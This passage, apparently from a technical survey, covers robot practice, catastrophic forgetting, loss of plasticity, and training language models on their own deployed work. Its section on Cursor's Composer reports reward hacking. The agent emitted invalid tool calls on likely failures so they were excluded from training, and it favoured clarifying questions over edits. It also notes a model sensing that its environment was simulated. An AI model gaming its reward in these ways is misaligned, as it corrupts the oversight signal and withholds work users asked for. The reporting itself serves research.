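| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots | Success labels and resets | 50% more successes per hour |
| Amin and colleagues, box assembly | Two rounds of 960 attempts | Success labels, resets, and corrections in 360 attempts per round | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Wang and colleagues, four tasks of 3 to 5 minutes | 4 hours on 16 robots, about 60 robot-hours across all eight tasks | Success labels and corrections | Average score from 0.79 to 0.91 |
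| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packaging | One working day on 96 robots | Success labels and resets | Success from 79.2% to 98.3% |

These measures aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues gave half marks for a step that the robot completed imperfectly or on a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded. They did give the same four hours to a rival method, which imitated successful attempts without estimating the value of actions and reached only 0.73. Practice time is also hard to compare, since Amin and colleagues counted attempts rather than hours. If every attempt at a box had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, one round would have taken 160 robot-hours.

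More practice did not always help. Box assembly became slower after the first round and improved only after the second. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with eight robots left the policy worse than at the start on two of the five tasks. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached 86.7%, but without the search for relevant successes, performance fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. A larger fleet supplies more varied successes but also uses more robot time. *SOP* (2026) found that going from one robot to four raised success after three hours from 80.5% to 92.5%, but four robots can collect four times as much experience in that time.

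Human teaching still accounted for most of the improvement in the 96-robot project. Across its five tasks, operators' corrections raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the robots' learning from their own attempts then raised it to 97.3%. The robots also depended on people to keep running, and on the day of the largest run all 96 stopped from noon until one because the operators were at lunch.

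Researchers have spent years trying to automate resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier systems that learned a second policy to undo the first, or arranged tasks so that one ended where another began. The paper's own system uses vision-language models to run the practice loop. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routines themselves. One routine finds a graphics card in a motherboard, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position so that the robot can practise inserting it again. Automation saves labour, but each attempt still takes time and wears the machine. *Deliberate Practice* (2026) therefore plans around the robot's expected downtime, choosing hard but rewarding skills when downtime is long and more cautious goals when it is short.

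A robot that learns several jobs in turn must also remember how to do the earlier ones. Two 2026 papers suggest that vision-language-action models can do this. *Simple Recipe Works* concludes that these models are "natural continual learners" when trained with RL, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports the finding stated in its title. The next section examines why networks forget and what prevents it.

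In the studies in the table, the robots practised under the researchers' supervision, and the final scores measure the resulting policies. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) comes closer to learning during deployment. Its controller decides whether to train a new policy as the robot works, and returns to the old one if the new one fails a check. The system had 50 attempts to learn each of three tasks that involved placing several objects within a time limit. On one task, the controller adopted an update and success in later tests rose from 7 out of 20 to 14 out of 20, though twenty tests are too few to measure the gain precisely. On another, it rejected the update and performance stayed at 40%, so the rejected update did little harm. On the third, it never trained a new policy.

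Commercial practice still separates training from deployment. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a faster method that trains a robot on one difficult stage of a job, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, using hours or even minutes of data. The company suggested that this "could even run directly during deployment". But customers of the service it opened in October 2026 still upload data and fine-tune a model before deploying it on their robots.

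## Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new information, even while it retains everything it has learned. An agent that learns by changing its weights has to avoid both problems for as long as it operates.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

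Even a model with only two weights can forget. Suppose the model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the model outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as required.

In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0, but the model outputs 0.5. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The second input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and it falls to 0. With weights (0, 0.5), the model gets B right but now outputs 0.5 on A.

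The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks. Training did not find them because nothing in task B caused the second weight to increase.

In the 1989 experiments mentioned earlier, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers. When they then trained it to add two, it suddenly lost the sums it had learned first. They found the same loss in a second experiment, modelled on an earlier study of human memory. Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits their paper and one by Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to researchers' attention.

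### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the two-weight model trains on A again after B until its answer is right, both weights rise equally and reach (0.25, 0.75). Another round of B and then A gives (0.125, 0.875), and further rounds bring the weights closer to (0, 1). The amount of old material matters. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. After training on supplied examples, the old behaviour's share of the model's output equals its share of the training data.

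Replay becomes more demanding the longer an agent learns, because the agent has to rehearse an ever larger collection of data. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, and add that a modern language model has already been through several rounds of training, each with its own data. When developers have a lot of new data, they often discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, old and new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that this can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Amin and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they restarted their robot policy from the pretrained model in every round.

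Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), doesn't need the old data during later training. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. When a model trains on B after A, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on A, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's answers on A depend on that weight. λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

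Both weights in the example matter equally to A, so F is 1 for each. If λ is also 1 and L_B is half the squared error, the best weights are (0.25, 0.5). The model then answers 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, an error of 0.25 on each. A larger λ would reduce the error on A but increase the error on B. The method can't find (0, 1) because it penalises each weight separately and doesn't account for how raising the second weight would make up for lowering the first. A penalty that covered pairs of weights could find it, but a network with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs.

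Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original, trained networks on handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled or rotated. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting significantly compared with ordinary training, but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. The method also requires a signal when a task ends, so that it can record the old weights. Researchers can provide this signal in an experiment. *A continual learning survey* (2019), for instance, compared 11 methods on image tasks with clear boundaries between them. An agent at work may get no such signal.

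A network can also store new knowledge in weights that its old abilities don't depend on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Lin and colleagues note that a network trained this way forgets less than one whose weights are all trained, but also learns less, because the added weights have limited capacity.

They tried a much larger store. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots. For each word or part of a word, the model makes four lookups in the pool and uses 32 slots in each. Training every slot that the model used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot i:

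score(i) = (slot i's share of the lookups in the new material) × log[(N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000), and nᵢ is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose a slot receives 1% of the lookups. If all 1,000 batches used it, the logarithm is 0 and so is the score. If only nine did, the score is about 0.046. Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores (500 in the main experiment) and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

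Lin and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after training the whole network and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates, which taught the new facts at least as well. The model needed changes to only 25 memory slots to answer that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

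These were all facts, which an agent could instead look up in its notes. Lin and colleagues had not yet tested whether sparse updates can teach a skill such as programming. The method also requires memory layers, which most models lack, although *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to already trained models. In its tests on factual questions, sparse updates again produced fast learning with little forgetting, while training the whole network badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

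### When a network stops learning

Dohare and colleagues tested for loss of plasticity with a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 categories of photograph from the ImageNet collection, which gave half a million possible tasks. A network might have to distinguish cats from houses in one task and school buses from stop signs in the next. For each task, it trained on 600 images from each category and then classified 100 new ones from each. They never retested old tasks, so forgetting could not directly lower the score.

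The networks classified up to 88% of images correctly in the early tasks. The researchers tried a range of step sizes, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 categories, adding five at a time while still training on the earlier ones. At first it was more accurate than a new network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 categories this advantage began to disappear, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

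The loss of the ability to learn was worse in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. An RL agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so that data can keep changing even when the environment doesn't. Stale data could not fully explain why SAC failed in the similar test by Elsayed and colleagues, and the same problem may have contributed.

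Inside the failing networks, many units had become dormant, which means that they were almost never active. Others had become near copies of one another, and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues reasoned that a new network learns well partly because it starts with small, random and therefore varied weights, and that training uses up this variety. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring it:

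1. The network trains on the next example in the usual way.
2. The algorithm updates a usefulness score u for every hidden unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit that is rarely active, or that later units mostly ignore, gets a low score.
3. It exempts units that are too new to have proved useful. In the test with 100 categories, a unit was safe for its first 1,000 updates.
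4. At a very low rate, it selects the least useful of the remaining units. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced one about every 200 updates.
5. It gives the selected unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The replacement therefore has no effect on the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

With this change, the networks kept learning through all 5,000 of the photograph tasks and showed no loss of plasticity in the test with 100 categories. A much simpler method, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also worked well on the photographs. The walking robot did best when the two methods were combined.

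Preserving plasticity can cause forgetting. The usefulness score reflects mostly the last few hundred updates, so a unit used only for a task that hasn't come up recently will score low, and the algorithm may replace it. Dohare and colleagues didn't measure this forgetting, because their experiments either never returned to old tasks or kept training on them.

Researchers had earlier considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese,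 which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

Practice in other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn it. The smallest models deteriorated straight after the first cycle and the one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was small, and the benefit that preceded it was only about 1.5% in the largest model. From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins:

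T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

In the formula, T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Earlier work is consistent with these figures: after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, models with a billion weights had become harder to fine-tune, but models with 7 billion had not. However, the figures extrapolate well beyond the largest model in the experiment.

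A working agent would take a long time to generate trillions of tokens of new experience. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline in three of the smaller models when they mixed all eight languages together from the start of training. Ordinary training may therefore reduce a model's plasticity before it is released. They found dormant units and growing weights in these models too, but neither matched the timing of the decline in every model, and the cause remains unknown.

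### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The source of the training examples also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote. In on-policy training, which includes most RL on language models, it learns from answers that its current version produced.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, an RL method that compares several attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely. The researchers then tested unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and programming. Among copies that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by RL had forgotten much less. A robot model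 that learned to pick up a can also forgot less about opening and closing drawers when it was trained by RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure the distance by the KL divergence on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and π(y) is the probability after training. In the following made-up case, a model can phrase a correct answer in two ways.

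| | Correct, usual phrasing | Correct, rare phrasing | Wrong | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| After on-policy RL | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0.51 |
| After imitating an expert who uses the rare phrasing | 2% | 88% | 10% | 1.79 |

Both trained models are right 90% of the time. RL made the correct answers the model already gave more likely and kept the ratio between the two phrasings the same. Imitation also made the model abandon its usual phrasing, which more than tripled the distance without improving accuracy.

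To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many sets of answers were equally correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

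They then trained the small network with supervised learning on labels they had calculated to be both correct and as close as possible to its original answers. The network forgot even less than it had with RL. A model trained to imitate an RL-trained model's answers retained as much as that model did. The advantage of RL therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on. It doesn't depend on learning from mistakes, since a version of RL that used only correct answers retained old abilities about as well.

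Other studies support the finding that on-policy RL forgets less, but several cast doubt on KL divergence as the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models were almost equally far from the original by another measure of distance, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

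*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that an RL-trained model moved further from the original than a supervised one but forgot less. The RL-trained model kept about 68% of the internal components that the original used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it seems, because the study began RL from the supervised model and measured distance on old tasks, while the claim in *RL's Razor* concerns distance on the new task.

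Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause severe forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the damage to words in the training answers that contradict the model's confident predictions. Leaving those words out of the training nearly eliminated forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model forgot less when the answers it imitated came from a larger model of the same family, and that the model trained this way outscored the RL-trained models on one hard science test.

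Not every kind of RL protects a model from forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study off-policy RL, which learns from behaviour that earlier versions of the policy produced. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes an off-policy method for language models. Every training run with this method eventually ended in catastrophic forgetting, with scores falling to zero. The researchers stopped training before that point.

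### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

RL needs a reward, and many jobs supply only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a way to learn from such examples on-policy. Self-distillation fine-tuning uses one model as both student and teacher, and relies on its ability to learn from a demonstration in its context window:

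1. The student receives a question x and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a second copy of the model, receives the same question together with an expert's demonstration c. It doesn't write an answer. Instead, it goes through the student's answer and calculates, at every point, how probable each possible next word would be.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's.
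4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, and the process repeats with another question.

The student thus learns to behave as if it had seen the demonstration. In the notation of the first section, the method moves information from the context c into the weights θ by reducing KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)). However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence in the opposite direction worked better in practice.

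The method depends on a good teacher that stays close to the original model. On a test of software tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. Its answers with the demonstration had a KL divergence of 0.68 from its usual answers, compared with 1.26 after supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, then tool use, then medical questions. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next. They also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. They tested it with questions about the facts themselves and with questions that depended on them indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian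 aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article always in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and 2.5 times as much computation. It also needs a capable model. On chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied odd habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. Some forgetting remained, and the method worked poorly for larger changes, such as getting a model to write out its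 reasoning when it didn't already. For the database job, someone would also have to supply correct queries as demonstrations.

Closely related methods have since had more serious problems. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation policy optimization, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts, such as an error message. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. After the first stage, the self-distilled model scored 56% in mathematics and the model trained with GRPO scored 45%. By the end, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had dropped to 34%, barely above its score before training. Its tool use score had fallen to 10%, from 49% before any training. The GRPO model learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

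GRPO and self-distillation both trained on the model's own answers, so on-policy data can't be enough to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ in forgetting because they get different amounts of feedback from each answer. GRPO gives a whole answer one score, while self-distillation corrects every word and so repeatedly passes on the teacher's errors and quirks. If the teacher is also updated to match the student, the errors can build up. In the version that updated the teacher fastest, performance fell to near zero after the third task.

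*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) found a related fault in a method whose teacher sees the correct solution. The student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never received, and its accuracy peaked within 20 training steps, then declined. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, describes losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length and attributes them to the kind of information the teacher gets.

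None of these results comes from directly repeating the three-skill experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues used a slow average for the teacher because they found that training became unstable when the teacher was the current student. *iSDFT* (2026) still describes their method as a choice of maximum plasticity, because the method treats the teacher's answer as the target and not just as a direction in which to move. Wang and colleagues tried updating the teacher at intervals and freezing it in between. In training on mathematics alone, this raised the average score across five tests from 65% to 72% for the fast-moving teacher.

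## Training language models on their own deployed work

A language model tends to forget less when it trains on its own answers than when it trains on answers from another source. A deployed agent produces its own answers constantly, but developers typically discard them. To train the model on them, a developer has to judge how good each answer was, use those judgements to update the weights, and check that the new version is better.

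### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the RL method in several of the experiments on forgetting, turns its comparison of attempts at one task into a number called the advantage. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

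Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a database question. Two succeed and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so if only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) compares its method with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 here.

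If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from tasks it sometimes gets right. A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 78% of groups.

Even a mixed group supplies little information. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of success is p, the average information per result is

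H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward gives an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and only 0.08 at 1%. An agent might take forty actions and write thousands of words for that fraction of a bit. If the attempt fails, the reward also penalizes a sensible first query as much as the mistake that spoiled the answer.

GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. A simulator can provide them, but Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLaaS* that a real environment can't easily be reset. An agent that has refunded a customer can't go back and try seven other responses. To train an agent on live work, a developer has to compare attempts at different tasks or get more information from each attempt.

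### Cursor's production loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a very large number of different tasks to compare. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

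0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. With the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the model would have had about as many accepted as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came mainly from withholding suggestions that users didn't want.

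Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job, because it reads files, runs commands and edits several parts of a program. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each round of live training works as follows:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. Training uses billions of tokens of these interactions to adjust all the model's weights.
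4. Cursor runs the new version through test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to customers who use the editor's "Auto" setting.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle keeps the training data close to on-policy. Even then, the reward is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

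Cursor tested the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but this comparison is better evidence of learning than a month-to-month rise in satisfaction. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or say how many rounds of training produced the gains.

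Composer still learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Live training avoids the mismatch between simulation and real use, but it depends on what users happen to do.

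### Where the loop goes wrong

Users often don't indicate clearly whether a model's output was good. In an open-source reconstruction of the Tab experiment, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer checks a long suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it, the editor has already recorded a rejection, which trains the model to treat the suggestion as bad.

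Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished job. It may also arrive too late for the current cycle. With a new version every five hours, feedback that takes a day will be about a model that Cursor has already replaced four times.

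Acceptance can also be a poor measure of whether suggestions help users. GitHub originally trained its Copilot completion model to maximise its acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and its new model raised that number by 20%. This measure takes longer to collect, and it still counts code that remains only because nobody has noticed a bug.

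Composer found two ways to exploit its reward. One used invalid tool calls, such as badly formed requests to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained these calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept its failures out of training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The second exploit is harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its score but a clarifying question could not. If a risky edit has an expected reward of −0.2, asking a question that earns 0 is the better choice, however clear the user's request. The same arithmetic leads the Tab model to withhold doubtful suggestions, but users ask Composer to finish a job. Composer's editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

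Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when an agent doesn't do its job. Their second case slightly weakens this argument, since Cursor caught the problem by monitoring. Reward hacking also happens in simulated training. Random Chaos, in a second-hand account of Composer 2.5, reports that the model had to rebuild deleted code and recovered some missing function signatures from a Python tool's cache and from compiled Java files.

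Training on user data also raises privacy problems, because code and conversations can contain trade secrets or personal details. Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses this. A user can delete a saved note, but a company can't easily remove one customer's influence from weights trained on millions of interactions. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues say in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) that such training requires transparency, consent and governance. They also warn that their method can't tell honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

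### Using feedback to locate the mistake

A failed program usually produces more than a fail mark. The computer may report a division by zero on line 73 and show the input that caused it. Hübotter and colleagues use this information through self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO, the method that later forgot badly in the four-skill sequence described in the previous section. Its teacher is a copy of the model that also sees the feedback, and each word of the original attempt gets its own advantage:

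A = log [probability of the word with the feedback / probability of the word without it]

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes the Python expression range(1, n + 1), and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher mainly lowers the probability of the part that makes the range include n. As a hypothetical illustration, if the probability of the "+" fell from 0.80 to 0.10, its advantage would be log(0.10/0.80), about −2.08. Tokens whose probability stayed the same would have an advantage of zero. SDPO needs only slightly more computation than GRPO.

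When the environment returns only a score, SDPO can show the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. If the environment returns an informative error message, SDPO can learn even when all eight attempts fail.

Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 131 competitive programming problems. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. The model practised on the problems it was scored on, with half of each problem's tests withheld during training, so the result is better evidence of how efficiently it learned those problems than of how it would do on new ones. On separate test questions in science and tool use, where the only feedback was a score, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. GRPO did better in some cases, including biology.

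To find out why SDPO worked, the researchers averaged its advantages across each attempt, so that every word got the same one, as in GRPO. This version did worse than the original SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the content of the feedback and its precise placement helped. SDPO depends on the model's ability to identify its own mistakes, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

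A user's next message can serve as feedback on a model's answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations, using each follow-up message to reassess the answer before it. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a general helpfulness test rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on the other four main tests rose slightly. The conversations came from a collection that researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original. Training on an unfiltered sample raised the win rate to 50.7% but lowered the score on hard mathematics and programming questions from 14.0 to 13.4.

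The method largely ignores irrelevant replies. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email. But the conversations were old logs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment didn't test a model learning from its own users.

### Learning from written rules

People often know what an agent should do before it tries anything. A shop might have 30 rules for discounts, such as 15% off for senior citizens who spend at least $50. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) trains such rules into a model's weights using only three example questions. The system splits the text into separate rules, generates thousands of practice questions, and identifies which rules apply to each. The model answers each question with only those rules in its context, and training teaches it to give the same answers without them.

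A model trained on 8,000 generated questions calculated the correct price for about 36% of 256 shopping carts, better than the original model did with all the rules in its context. Training on the three examples alone gave 3%. Training on the generated questions with all 30 rules in the teacher's context gave 30%, so leaving out the irrelevant rules helped. The 36% model still got nearly two-thirds of the prices wrong, which is too many for a shop to use it.

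*SIEVE* needs less real experience but more computing, since it turns three real examples into thousands of artificial ones. The model's weaknesses also limit its results. Llama 3.1 8B priced only 4.5% of the carts correctly with the rules in context, and 3.4% after training.

Written comments can also train a grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a smaller grading model learned as much from an expert AI grader's comments alone as from the comments together with the scores and the reasoning behind them. If human comments work as well, a supervisor could explain what was wrong with an agent's report without having to score it.

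### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of facts that follow from the passage. A copy of the model trains on the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. RL uses the copy's score as the reward to teach the model to write more useful lists.

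Before any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself hardly helped.

| Training material | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

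The system has to train and test a model to evaluate each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take about four to six hours if the system tested them one at a time. Someone also has to supply questions about every passage used in the RL stage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied updates in sequence, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

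In principle, a self-edit could rewrite any part of an agent, including the software around the model. But according to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), both the original system and the paper's own follow-up let the model choose only training data and settings, and keep the weight-update procedure fixed.

### Training on a single problem

Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights to suit the current input. Zweiger and colleagues used it on visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. Their system generated altered versions of the examples, such as rotations and flips, and trained a small model on them before it answered. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in its context. When it chose its own training plans, 20% of them led to a correct answer before RL trained it to choose them, and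 72.5% did afterwards. A plan designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked only puzzles that such a plan could solve.

Hübotter and colleagues applied RL to single programming problems in a similar way. Ordinary RL learns nothing from a pass/fail reward until the model finds its first solution, and by then the search is over, but SDPO can learn from the error messages of failed attempts. The researchers compared three ways of using up to 2,750 attempts on nine very hard problems.

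| Method | Chance of finding a solution |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts by the unchanged model | 41.5% |
| Repeated attempts with earlier feedback in context | 35.6% |
| Repeated attempts with SDPO updates to the weights | 53.2% |

On one problem, only SDPO found a solution, after 321 attempts. In most cases the teacher couldn't initially solve the problem, even with feedback, but it could still identify the wrong parts of an attempt. The feedback from hundreds of attempts also became too long for the context window, but training could keep incorporating it into the weights.

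This use of RL makes sense for a valuable problem with an automatic checker. Hübotter and colleagues did not test whether the changed weights help with later problems.

### Updating a model while it works

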